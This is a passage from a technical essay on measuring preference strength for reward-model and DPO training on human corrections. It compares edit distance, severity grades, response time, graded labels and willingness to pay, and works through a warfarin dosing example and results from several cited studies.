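One simple rule sets the margin to 3 times the normalised edit distance. A pair whose edit distance equals the length of the draft then gets a margin of 3, the margin Meta gave its strongest human grade in the larger of its two sets of margins. For comparison, suppose a reviewer grades severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical), and gives the dose correction 3 and the other two edits 1. The table shows how hard each pair pushes on the reward model when all reward gaps are zero. The ordinary loss would give every pair a push of 0.50.

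| | Strength from distance | Push as margin | Push as weight | Strength from severity | Push as margin | Push as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A (dose) | 0.075 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Edit B (repetition) | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Edit C (rewording) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

With a distance-based margin, the dose correction gets about the same push as with no margin. The error is limited because a positive margin can only add to the ordinary push, while a weight can also reduce it. With distance-based weights, the dose correction supplies 3% of the total push from the three pairs, compared with a third under the ordinary loss and 60% with severity-based weights. A developer who is unsure about a measure of strength therefore risks less by using it as a margin.

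The factor of 3 is arbitrary, because edit distance counts tokens, reward gaps are measured in log-odds, and a correction doesn't determine how to convert one to the other. Giving the dose correction a margin of 3 would take a factor of 120, which would raise the margins for the deletion and the rewording to 36 and 48. With the factor kept at 3, counting characters instead of tokens would cut the dose correction's margin to 0.014.

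Misra and colleagues' theory includes a conversion factor, β, but assumes that the developer already knows its value. A developer could instead choose the factor that best predicts people's graded preferences, but someone who has those grades could use them directly. No positive factor would change the order of the three edits.

### Edit distance as noise

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use edit distance in the opposite way. They argue that two responses to a prompt often differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task, such as the writing style of an answer to a factual question, and that a model may learn these differences instead of the useful ones. A good training pair should then have a large difference in quality and few other differences. Their score for a pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

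$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta_r)-0.5}{\Delta_e+\Delta_p+1}$$

Here Δ<sub>r</sub> is the reward gap according to an existing reward model, Δ<sub>e</sub> is the edit distance in tokens, and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the absolute difference between the two texts' log-probabilities under the reference model.

If we apply this to the corrections, using the severity grades in place of Δ<sub>r</sub> and ignoring Δ<sub>p</sub>, the dose correction scores 0.23, the deletion 0.018 and the rewording 0.014. The dose correction ranks first only because the formula includes the severity grade.

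Huang and Goyal built training sets from 60,000 prompts. Some sets paired two responses from the same model. Others paired responses from two models, and either let a reward model pick the better one or always marked the stronger model's response as preferred. They trained small chatbots on these sets with DPO and measured how much each one's AlpacaEval win rate improved:

| Average over the training set | Correlation with improvement |
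|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.55 |
| Reward gap | 0.43 |
| DCRM | 0.59 |

DCRM's correlation was lower on two other benchmarks, at 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

The negative correlation for edit distance is hard to interpret, because the sets with the largest distances also paired responses from two models with different styles. In one of these sets, the preferred responses contained more emojis, and the trained model started to use more of them. The paired responses were also written independently and differed by several hundred tokens on average, whereas the largest warfarin correction changes 16. A correlation over that range is weak evidence about whether a 16-token correction should count for more than a one-token correction.

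A better test held the pool of responses fixed. Llama 2 7B wrote five responses to each prompt, and the researchers picked one pair per prompt by different rules:

| Rule for picking pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Largest reward gap | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.0% | 14.6% |
| DCRM without the reward gap | 14.8% | 13.0% |

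The last rule, which picks the two most similar responses, worked badly. Removing edit distance from the formula raised one win rate and lowered the other, so this test gives no clear sign that edit distance helped. DCRM did better with other models. For Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 24.8%, compared with 22.8% for picking the largest reward gap. But the researchers used the score only to choose pairs, so none of these results shows how edit distance would work as a margin or a weight.

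One of their side experiments does suggest that corrections have an advantage. It used people's solutions to mathematics problems as the preferred texts and Llama 2's own as the rejected ones. After DPO, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model tended to produce repetitive sentences full of nonsensical calculations. The human solutions contained more digits, and the model seems to have learned to write more digits instead of learning the reasoning. A person who corrects a draft usually keeps much of its wording, so the pair should contain fewer such accidental differences.

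### How much does the gap matter to DPO?

Even an accurate measure of strength might add little to DPO. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separately varied the quality of the preferred response and the gap between the two responses, measuring quality with a reward model's scores. With gaps of similar size, better preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by pairing the same preferred responses with worse rejected ones raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

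The result concerns gaps in the data, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from margins in the loss. But it suggests that the quality of the corrected text matters more than its distance from the draft. By that standard, distance weights would do badly in the warfarin example, because 97% of the weight would go to the deletion and the rewording, which both leave the overdose in place.

### Training on translators' corrections

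The most relevant study of real corrections is about translation. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue that corrections are reliable preferences by construction, because editors change a translation to make it better. They contrast this with having people choose between two plausible translations, which earlier research had found less reliable than having them give ratings on a five-point scale.

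They used 7,000 machine translations from English into German and 9,290 from English into Russian, each with a professional-style post-edit from a public translation competition. The German texts came from Wikipedia and the Russian ones from Microsoft's software. Editors left 6% of the German translations and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged. In the test data, the corrections took about 36 edits per 100 words for German and 17 for Russian.

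The researchers trained Tower, a multilingual language model, with a relative of DPO called IPO (identity preference optimization). Let *h* be the expression that DPO uses as its reward gap, before multiplying by β. The IPO loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This squared loss trains the gap for every pair towards the same target, 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so the corrected translation should become about 150 times more likely relative to the draft than it was before training. An unchanged translation gives no signal, because its gap with itself is always zero. Berger and colleagues kept unchanged translations because they also trained some models to imitate the corrected text, and these translations are useful for that.

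The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that estimates translation quality from the source text and the translation, on a scale up to 100:

| | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human corrections | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Tower before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Imitation | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| IPO and imitation losses combined | 97.5 | 93.7 |
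| Imitation, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Imitation, then the combined loss | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Before training, Tower often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text, and IPO alone did not fix this. The best results came from teaching the model to imitate the corrections and then training it on the pairs. The second stage added 0.6 points for German and 1.2 for Russian, so it helped at least as much for Russian, where the corrections were lighter. But the two data sets also differ in language and subject, and no human rated the trained models' translations. Some of these translations scored higher than the human corrections, which may partly reflect a bias in XCOMET.

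The models also learned only part of the preference. Before training, Tower gave the corrected text a higher average log-probability than the draft for 58% of the German test pairs. The best method raised this to 70%.

### One target for every pair

Berger and colleagues point out that a single target may not suit every pair. If two translations share a long beginning, the remaining tokens have to produce the whole gap. In the warfarin example, a gap of 5 averages about 0.3 per token in the rewording, but in the dose correction most of it falls on one token.

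Suppose the model gives "50" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 30%, and ignore the words that follow. A gap of 5 raises the odds of "5" over "50" from 1:2 to about 74:1. Those odds are reasonable for a dose if the model's input shows that 5 mg is right, but they are far too high for a choice between two equally good words.

A target proportional to edit distance would require the same change from each changed token. If the rewording keeps its target of 5, the dose correction gets a target of 0.31. The odds in favour of "5" then rise only from 0.5 to 0.68, so a model that hit its target exactly would still assign a higher probability to the overdose. Scaling by distance solves the practical problem that Berger and colleagues describe because it accounts for how many tokens can share the change. It doesn't measure how strongly the editor prefers the edit, and in this case it gives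 the stronger preference a smaller target.

### Why both texts can become less likely

Berger and colleagues found that both the corrected translations and the drafts were less likely after IPO than before. This also happens with DPO. Its loss depends only on the gap, which widens even when both probabilities fall, as long as the draft's falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred text's probability "likelihood displacement".

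A little calculus shows when to expect it. Let *a* be the gradient of the corrected text's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest, and let *b* be the same for the draft. A DPO step moves the parameters along *a* − *b*. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{corrected text: } \|a\|^2-a\cdot b \qquad\qquad \text{draft: } a\cdot b-\|b\|^2$$

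If the gradients point in unrelated directions, *a* · *b* is zero, so the corrected text becomes more likely and the draft less likely. If they point in the same direction, but *a* has length 1 and *b* has length 2, the corrected text changes by −1 and the draft by −2. Both texts become less likely, and the lost probability goes to other texts, but the loss still falls because the gap between the two grows by 1.

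Small corrections produce similar gradients because the two texts share most of their words. Words before the first change have the same context in both texts, so their gradients cancel. Words after it have slightly different contexts, so their gradients don't cancel exactly. Suppose a later word has a probability of 0.9 in the corrected text and 0.8 in the draft. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word is one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the score up by 0.1 in one context and down by 0.2 in the other. If the contexts are so similar that the model treats them alike, DPO makes a correct word less likely in both.

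Pal and colleagues (2024), who built the Smaug model, had named low edit distance as a cause of this problem. Razin and colleagues tested that by sorting pairs from a general chatbot dataset by normalised edit distance and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Edit distance did not predict which groups would have the problem, and the preferred texts became more likely in nearly all groups.

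CHES, a score based on the model's internal representations of the two texts, did predict it. The score has the same form as *a* · *b* − ‖*a*‖², but uses the summed representations of each text instead of the gradients. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. A deletion such as Edit B may therefore be riskier than a substitution, even though its edit distance is larger.

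The test doesn't rule out a problem with small corrections, because its pairs were mostly separate responses to the same prompt, and very few are likely to have differed by only one token in 40. But another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that the preferred answer can become less likely even when the normalised distance is high. They trained a small model, OLMo 1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. These answers share no tokens, so their normalised distance is 1. The probability of "No" still fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, while "Yes" became more likely.

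The effect can be serious in realistic training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals went to harmful answers. In the warfarin example, the lost probability could go to a harmless paraphrase or to a third dose.

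### What researchers have tried

The most common remedy adds an imitation loss, which directly raises the probability of the corrected text. Berger and colleagues included one in their combined loss, and adding one also prevented the fall in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. A developer with few corrections may not be able to discard 95% of them, and the filter could remove many small edits that fix serious errors.

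*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the imitation loss is hard to balance. With common settings, it pulls the model toward the preferred text at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the model may drift far from the reference. With a much smaller weight, it fails to solve the problem. Imitation also trains the model to copy whatever the editor left unchanged, so applying it to Edit B or Edit C would teach the model to write "50 mg".

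Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred text becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues object that the model can still minimise this loss by driving the rejected text's probability to zero, without making the preferred text any more likely. Their alternative limits how much lowering the rejected text's probability can reduce the loss, by replacing the model's probability for that text with a mixture of the model's and the reference's. With an equal mixture and a single training pair, the preferred text's probability can't fall below half its original value as long as the loss keeps decreasing.

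Other methods change how much each token counts. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) suggests penalising only the tokens that the editor removed, because plain DPO penalises the whole draft even though most of its words are also in the corrected version. *TD-DPO* (2026) tried several kinds of token weighting to make a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism, using pairs that shared long passages and differed in a few places. Changing the weights only in the rejected text disturbed the shared words least and gave the best balance between reducing sycophancy and keeping the model's other abilities. *GAW-PO* (2026) works without edit locations. It estimates which tokens in the rejected text could not be penalised without harming preferred behaviour, and gives them less weight.

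*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a version of DPO that starts at the point where the model went wrong and compares only the original passage with its replacement. The paper's main method trains on the replacement without penalising the original. The paper leaves a comparison of the two methods to future work.

These token-level methods suggest a better use for the edit distance calculation. Finding the smallest number of edits also identifies which tokens changed, so training can target the dose instead of the 39 tokens around it. The calculation still doesn't show how strong the training signal should be.

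### The missing experiment

There seems to be no controlled test of edit distance as a margin or weight on human corrections. Misra and colleagues analysed a method that learns from edit distance but didn't run it, and Berger and colleagues gave every correction the same target. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu and Singhal (2025) criticise margins that are simple functions of ratings and instead learn margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. They report better text generation than with other margin-based methods, but they didn't test edit distance.

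A useful experiment would train the same model on the same corrections four times: one run with no margin, one with a constant margin, one with margins based on edit distance, and one with those same margins shuffled at random among the pairs. If the shuffled margins worked as well as the real ones, edit distance would be adding no useful information about individual pairs. People would also need to judge the resulting texts and grade the remaining errors. If edit distance were the measure of success, a model that avoided the need for long rewrites could score best while still getting doses wrong.

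## What measures preference strength better than edit distance?

Asking people how much better one text is than the other probably works better than measuring the edit between them. The question adds little time to each judgment, and the answers are informative, though noisy. Developers could also collect signals without asking anything, such as how quickly a person chooses. These signals work well in simulations, but in a test on real annotators, using response time did worse than using no signal.

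### Grades such as "much better" and "slightly better"

If a grade reflects the strength of a preference, people should repeat their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, includes a small test of this. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

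| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but a rough 95% interval runs from −7 to 37 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 75 judgments come from only ten people. Even so, the researchers considered the "slightly better" judgments too inconsistent to use for testing their reward model.

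Khorasani and colleagues ran a much larger check on the graded preferences from HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's judgment of a pair, kept the pair if the remaining annotators agreed on the better response, and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed with them. When the others' average grade was 1.5 or less on a scale from 1 to 3, the held-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, all 3,929 held-out judgments agreed with the others.

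A perfect score on that many human judgments looks suspicious. If Nvidia removed outlying grades, as it did with HelpSteer2, it would have removed most of the disagreement with strong preferences before the check. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that grades are informative, but not that the steps between them are equal. A developer who uses 1, 2 and 3 as margins assumes equal steps.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the dataset, reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This could come almost entirely from agreement about which response is better, rather than how much better it is. If two annotators always agreed on the better response but each picked one of three strengths at random, weighted kappa would still be 0.86.

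People may also use the same grades differently. Annotators from one of the two firms that labelled the data gave strong grades more often than those from the other. The researchers suggest that the first firm may train its annotators to do so, but the difference could also arise because the firms worked on different tasks. Individual annotators can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an annotator gave exactly the same response two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers were searching for such cases, so the number doesn't show how common they are.

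*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes learning the boundaries between grades from the data, which avoids assuming that the grades are equally spaced. The resulting models predict the strength of new preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because always guessing the middle grade on a three-grade scale would be within one grade every time.

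Asking annotators to grade the strength of a preference adds little work because most of their effort goes into reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also gave feedback on individual passages. A single question about strength should add less than those 36 seconds. Reliable grades cost more because they require several raters. For spoken responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating.

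There is some evidence that finer rating scales help in training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), DPO on five-point toxicity ratings reduced a model's toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.225 for three-point and 0.198 for binary ratings.

### Does a fast choice mean a strong preference?

People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model of this, the drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them, and the evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. If *g* is that difference and the threshold is 1, the probability of choosing the better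 option and the average decision time are

$$P=\sigma(2g),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\tanh g}{g}$$

With a difference of 3, people choose the better text 99.8% of the time. With a difference of 6, they choose it 99.999% of the time. Telling these cases apart by counting votes would take a huge number of judges, but the second decision takes half as long on average. In principle, response time could therefore distinguish a dangerous error from an obvious spelling mistake even when nearly everyone chooses correctly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly proves that binary labels are not always enough for reward models to adapt to new people, and shows that adding response times solves the problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

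Response time is hard to use because it includes the time people spend reading. For text, reading can take much longer than the decision, and the time depends on what the text says. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss that is less sensitive to errors in estimating decision time, and it outperformed ordinary training in all their experiments. But they simulated every response time, even in the experiment that used real pairs of images, so the results show that the method works if people behave according to the model.

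The model may not fit corrections that need checking. A pharmacist might reject 50 mg of warfarin at a glance, while a doctor who checks the patient's record first would take longer to choose without caring any less.

### Ranking comparisons instead of measuring them

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid converting seconds into utility. Their method uses a signal such as response time only to rank comparisons within a group where the signal should mean roughly the same thing. It has five steps:

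1. Group the comparisons, for example by annotator and length of text.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred text first.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest according to the signal (for response time, fastest first), and put a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom.
4. Have the reward model calculate the reward gap for each comparison.
5. Train the reward model to make the observed ranking more probable.

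The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. If *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are the reward gaps in ranked order, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{g_j}}{e^{g_j}+e^{g_{j+1}}+\cdots+e^{g_k}+1}$$

Each fraction is the probability that comparison *j* comes next among those not yet ranked. The 1 in the denominator is the dummy item (*e*⁰ = 1). Every comparison has to rank above the dummy item, so the model learns which text is better as well as which preferences are stronger. With only one comparison in a group, the fraction becomes σ(*g*) and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so comparisons without a signal can stay in the training data. The loss uses only the order of response times, so times of 1, 2 and 3 seconds have the same effect as times of 1, 10 and 100 seconds.

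Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on small simulated datasets, in which response times varied between groups as they would between fast and slow annotators. The table shows the correlation between the true and learned sizes of utility differences:

| Simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
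| Random noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Response time helped when the method ranked comparisons within groups, but pooling the groups made the results worse than ignoring response time. Pooling edit sizes across doctors could cause the same problem, because some doctors edit many times as much as others.

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses with four judgments per pair from a pool of 227 annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one judgment per pair, with different signals of strength, and averaged the results over 30 runs. RewardBench 2 is a newer and harder version of the benchmark used to compare the margin and scaled losses:

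| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Agreement gave the largest gain, and with this signal ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agreement score uses four judgments per pair and the ordinary model was trained on only one. The score also counts a clear preference twice as much as a slight one, so it partly reflects how strong people said their preferences were. Each correction usually comes from a single user, so a developer would have to pay other people to judge the corrections before using this signal.

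Stated strength alone gained 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade to be ranked against, so the method could use only part of the information. Response time did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the recorded times included answering further questions and writing justifications. In separate simulated control tasks, where the signal came from the true scores, ResponseRank generally led to better behaviour, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

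Ranking by a useless signal scored about five points lower than using no signal. So a developer who tries ResponseRank with a doubtful signal could end up with a worse reward model than one trained on plain preferences.

### Ranking edits within one editor and one type

ResponseRank could use edit distance as its signal, though nobody seems to have tested this. A developer would group corrections by editor and edit type, and perhaps by draft length, then rank the corrections within each group from the largest edit to the smallest. Grouping by editor would keep differences in editing habits from affecting the rankings, and grouping by type would stop long rewordings from ranking above short factual corrections.

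The warfarin example shows why grouping by type matters. Suppose a developer puts all three corrections in one group, where edit distance ranks them C, B, A. When every reward gap is zero, the loss pushes the gap for the rewording up with a force of 0.75 and the gap for the deletion up with 0.42, but it pushes the gap for the dose correction down with a force of 0.08, so training at first favours the overdose. This happens because the loss pushes the lowest-ranked correction below the others, and with three in a group, that outweighs the push to keep it above the dummy item. The push on the dose correction turns upward once the other gaps have grown. If the corrections were ranked by severity instead, the downward push would fall on the rewording, where it would do little harm.

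Grouping edits by type solves only part of the problem. Suppose the same doctor also changes "with water" to "after food", another factual correction. That edit has a distance of 2 tokens and the dose correction only 1, so edit distance ranks the less serious correction first. The food correction gets an initial push of 0.67 and the dose correction 0.17, while the ordinary loss would give each 0.50. Edit distance might do better within a group of rewordings, where short edits that prevent serious harm are probably rarer.

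The groups would also be small. A doctor may correct only a few factual errors in a month, and many of those corrections change a single token, so they tie. ResponseRank can't rank ties, so it puts tied comparisons into separate rankings. A correction left alone in its ranking gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the method might change nothing for many short factual corrections. That is safer than ranking them wrongly, but it doesn't measure how important they are. A developer would also need to label each edit's type, and language models make many errors when they do this.

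### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. To prove that ordinal labels ("this one is better") are not enough, they describe two people who agree on the better response to every prompt, but one cares most about a medical question and the other about the style of an email. Their labels are identical, but they may want different models. If they do, an algorithm given only the labels will disappoint one of them, because it must choose the same model for both.

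This matters in practice because training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began.

The study measured preference strength in money because, unlike grades, money has a scale on which $5 is worth five times as much as $1, assuming that small sums don't change how much a person values money. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they chose the better response and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other one. Some judgments measured the difference against a reference improvement worth 1 unit instead of in dollars. The labelers reported that pricing took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. On a small set that more than one of them judged, their answers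 matched about 67% of the time.

Their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), rescales the prices to suit a squared loss, then uses that loss to train DPO's implied reward gap towards the rescaled price. This loss is like the IPO loss that Berger and colleagues used on translators' corrections, except that each pair has its own target.

The best evidence that the prices measure preference strength comes from a small test. Labelers priced the differences between two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO, which uses the prices, chose a model the labeler preferred or liked equally in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, which uses only ordinal labels. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for CDPO and 33% for DPO. However, the same people gave both the prices and the overall preferences, and may have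 tried to be consistent.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the prices and tested it on new pairs:

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the better response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

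CDPO did better on expensive and substantive differences and worse on stylistic ones, as expected if people pay more for substance. But overall, both methods were close to chance. The results also depended heavily on β, which was 0.1 in these runs. With a β of 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of the pairs correctly and DPO ranked 50% correctly. With a β of 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly.

Labelers did not have to pay the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. If a labeler overstates every price by the same factor, dividing by the spread of that labeler's prices also removes the error. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to give people a reason to answer honestly. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The researchers then picked one model at random and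 compared the bid with a cost price that the bid could not affect. Participants who bid too low could miss a worthwhile subscription, and those who bid too high could pay too much. This method works better for whole models than for single corrections, which are hard to sell.

The price a person would pay for an edit also depends on what they know. A patient who doesn't recognise 50 mg of warfarin as an overdose would pay nothing for Edit A.

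### Comparing the measures

The table covers what each measure would add to a log of corrections:

| Measure | What it observes | Extra cost | Main confound | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much text changed | None | Editing habits, and short edits that fix serious errors | Correlation of 0.21 with clinical harm in the transcripts Ellis and colleagues studied |
| Edit type with severity | What the change does and the harm it prevents | An expert reviewer | Reviewers grade subtle errors inconsistently | Experts strongly preferred correct answers to ones with major factual errors in Wu and Aji's test |
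| Correction time | How long the editor worked | Logging software | Reading and checking, and the editor's speed | Moderate correlations with other measures of effort, but no direct test against preference strength |
| Graded labels | How much better the person says the text is | One question | People use the scale differently | Gains of about one point from the scaled loss in the Nvidia experiments |
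| Response time | How quickly someone chooses between two texts | A separate comparison of the two texts | Reading time and other tasks | Simulations only; it lowered scores on MultiPref |
| Willingness to pay | The price someone puts on the improvement | 6–10% more time than choosing | Knowledge, and payments that are only hypothetical | Prices predicted which model labelers preferred in 90% of cases, against 83% for ordinal labels |

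Response time can't directly measure preference strength in corrections, because an editor never chooses between two finished texts. Someone would have to show both versions to a judge and time the choice, and the judge could also grade how strongly they prefer one version.

For most developers, the easiest improvement would be to ask editors for a grade when they finish correcting a text. Writers in the LAMP study did something similar, scoring each paragraph before and after editing. For medical notes, it would be better to ask about the most important change, because a grade for the whole note wouldn't show whether the dose or the wording mattered more. Neither question will reveal a wrong dose that the editor overlooks, and only a reviewer who knows the right dose can grade how severe that error is.
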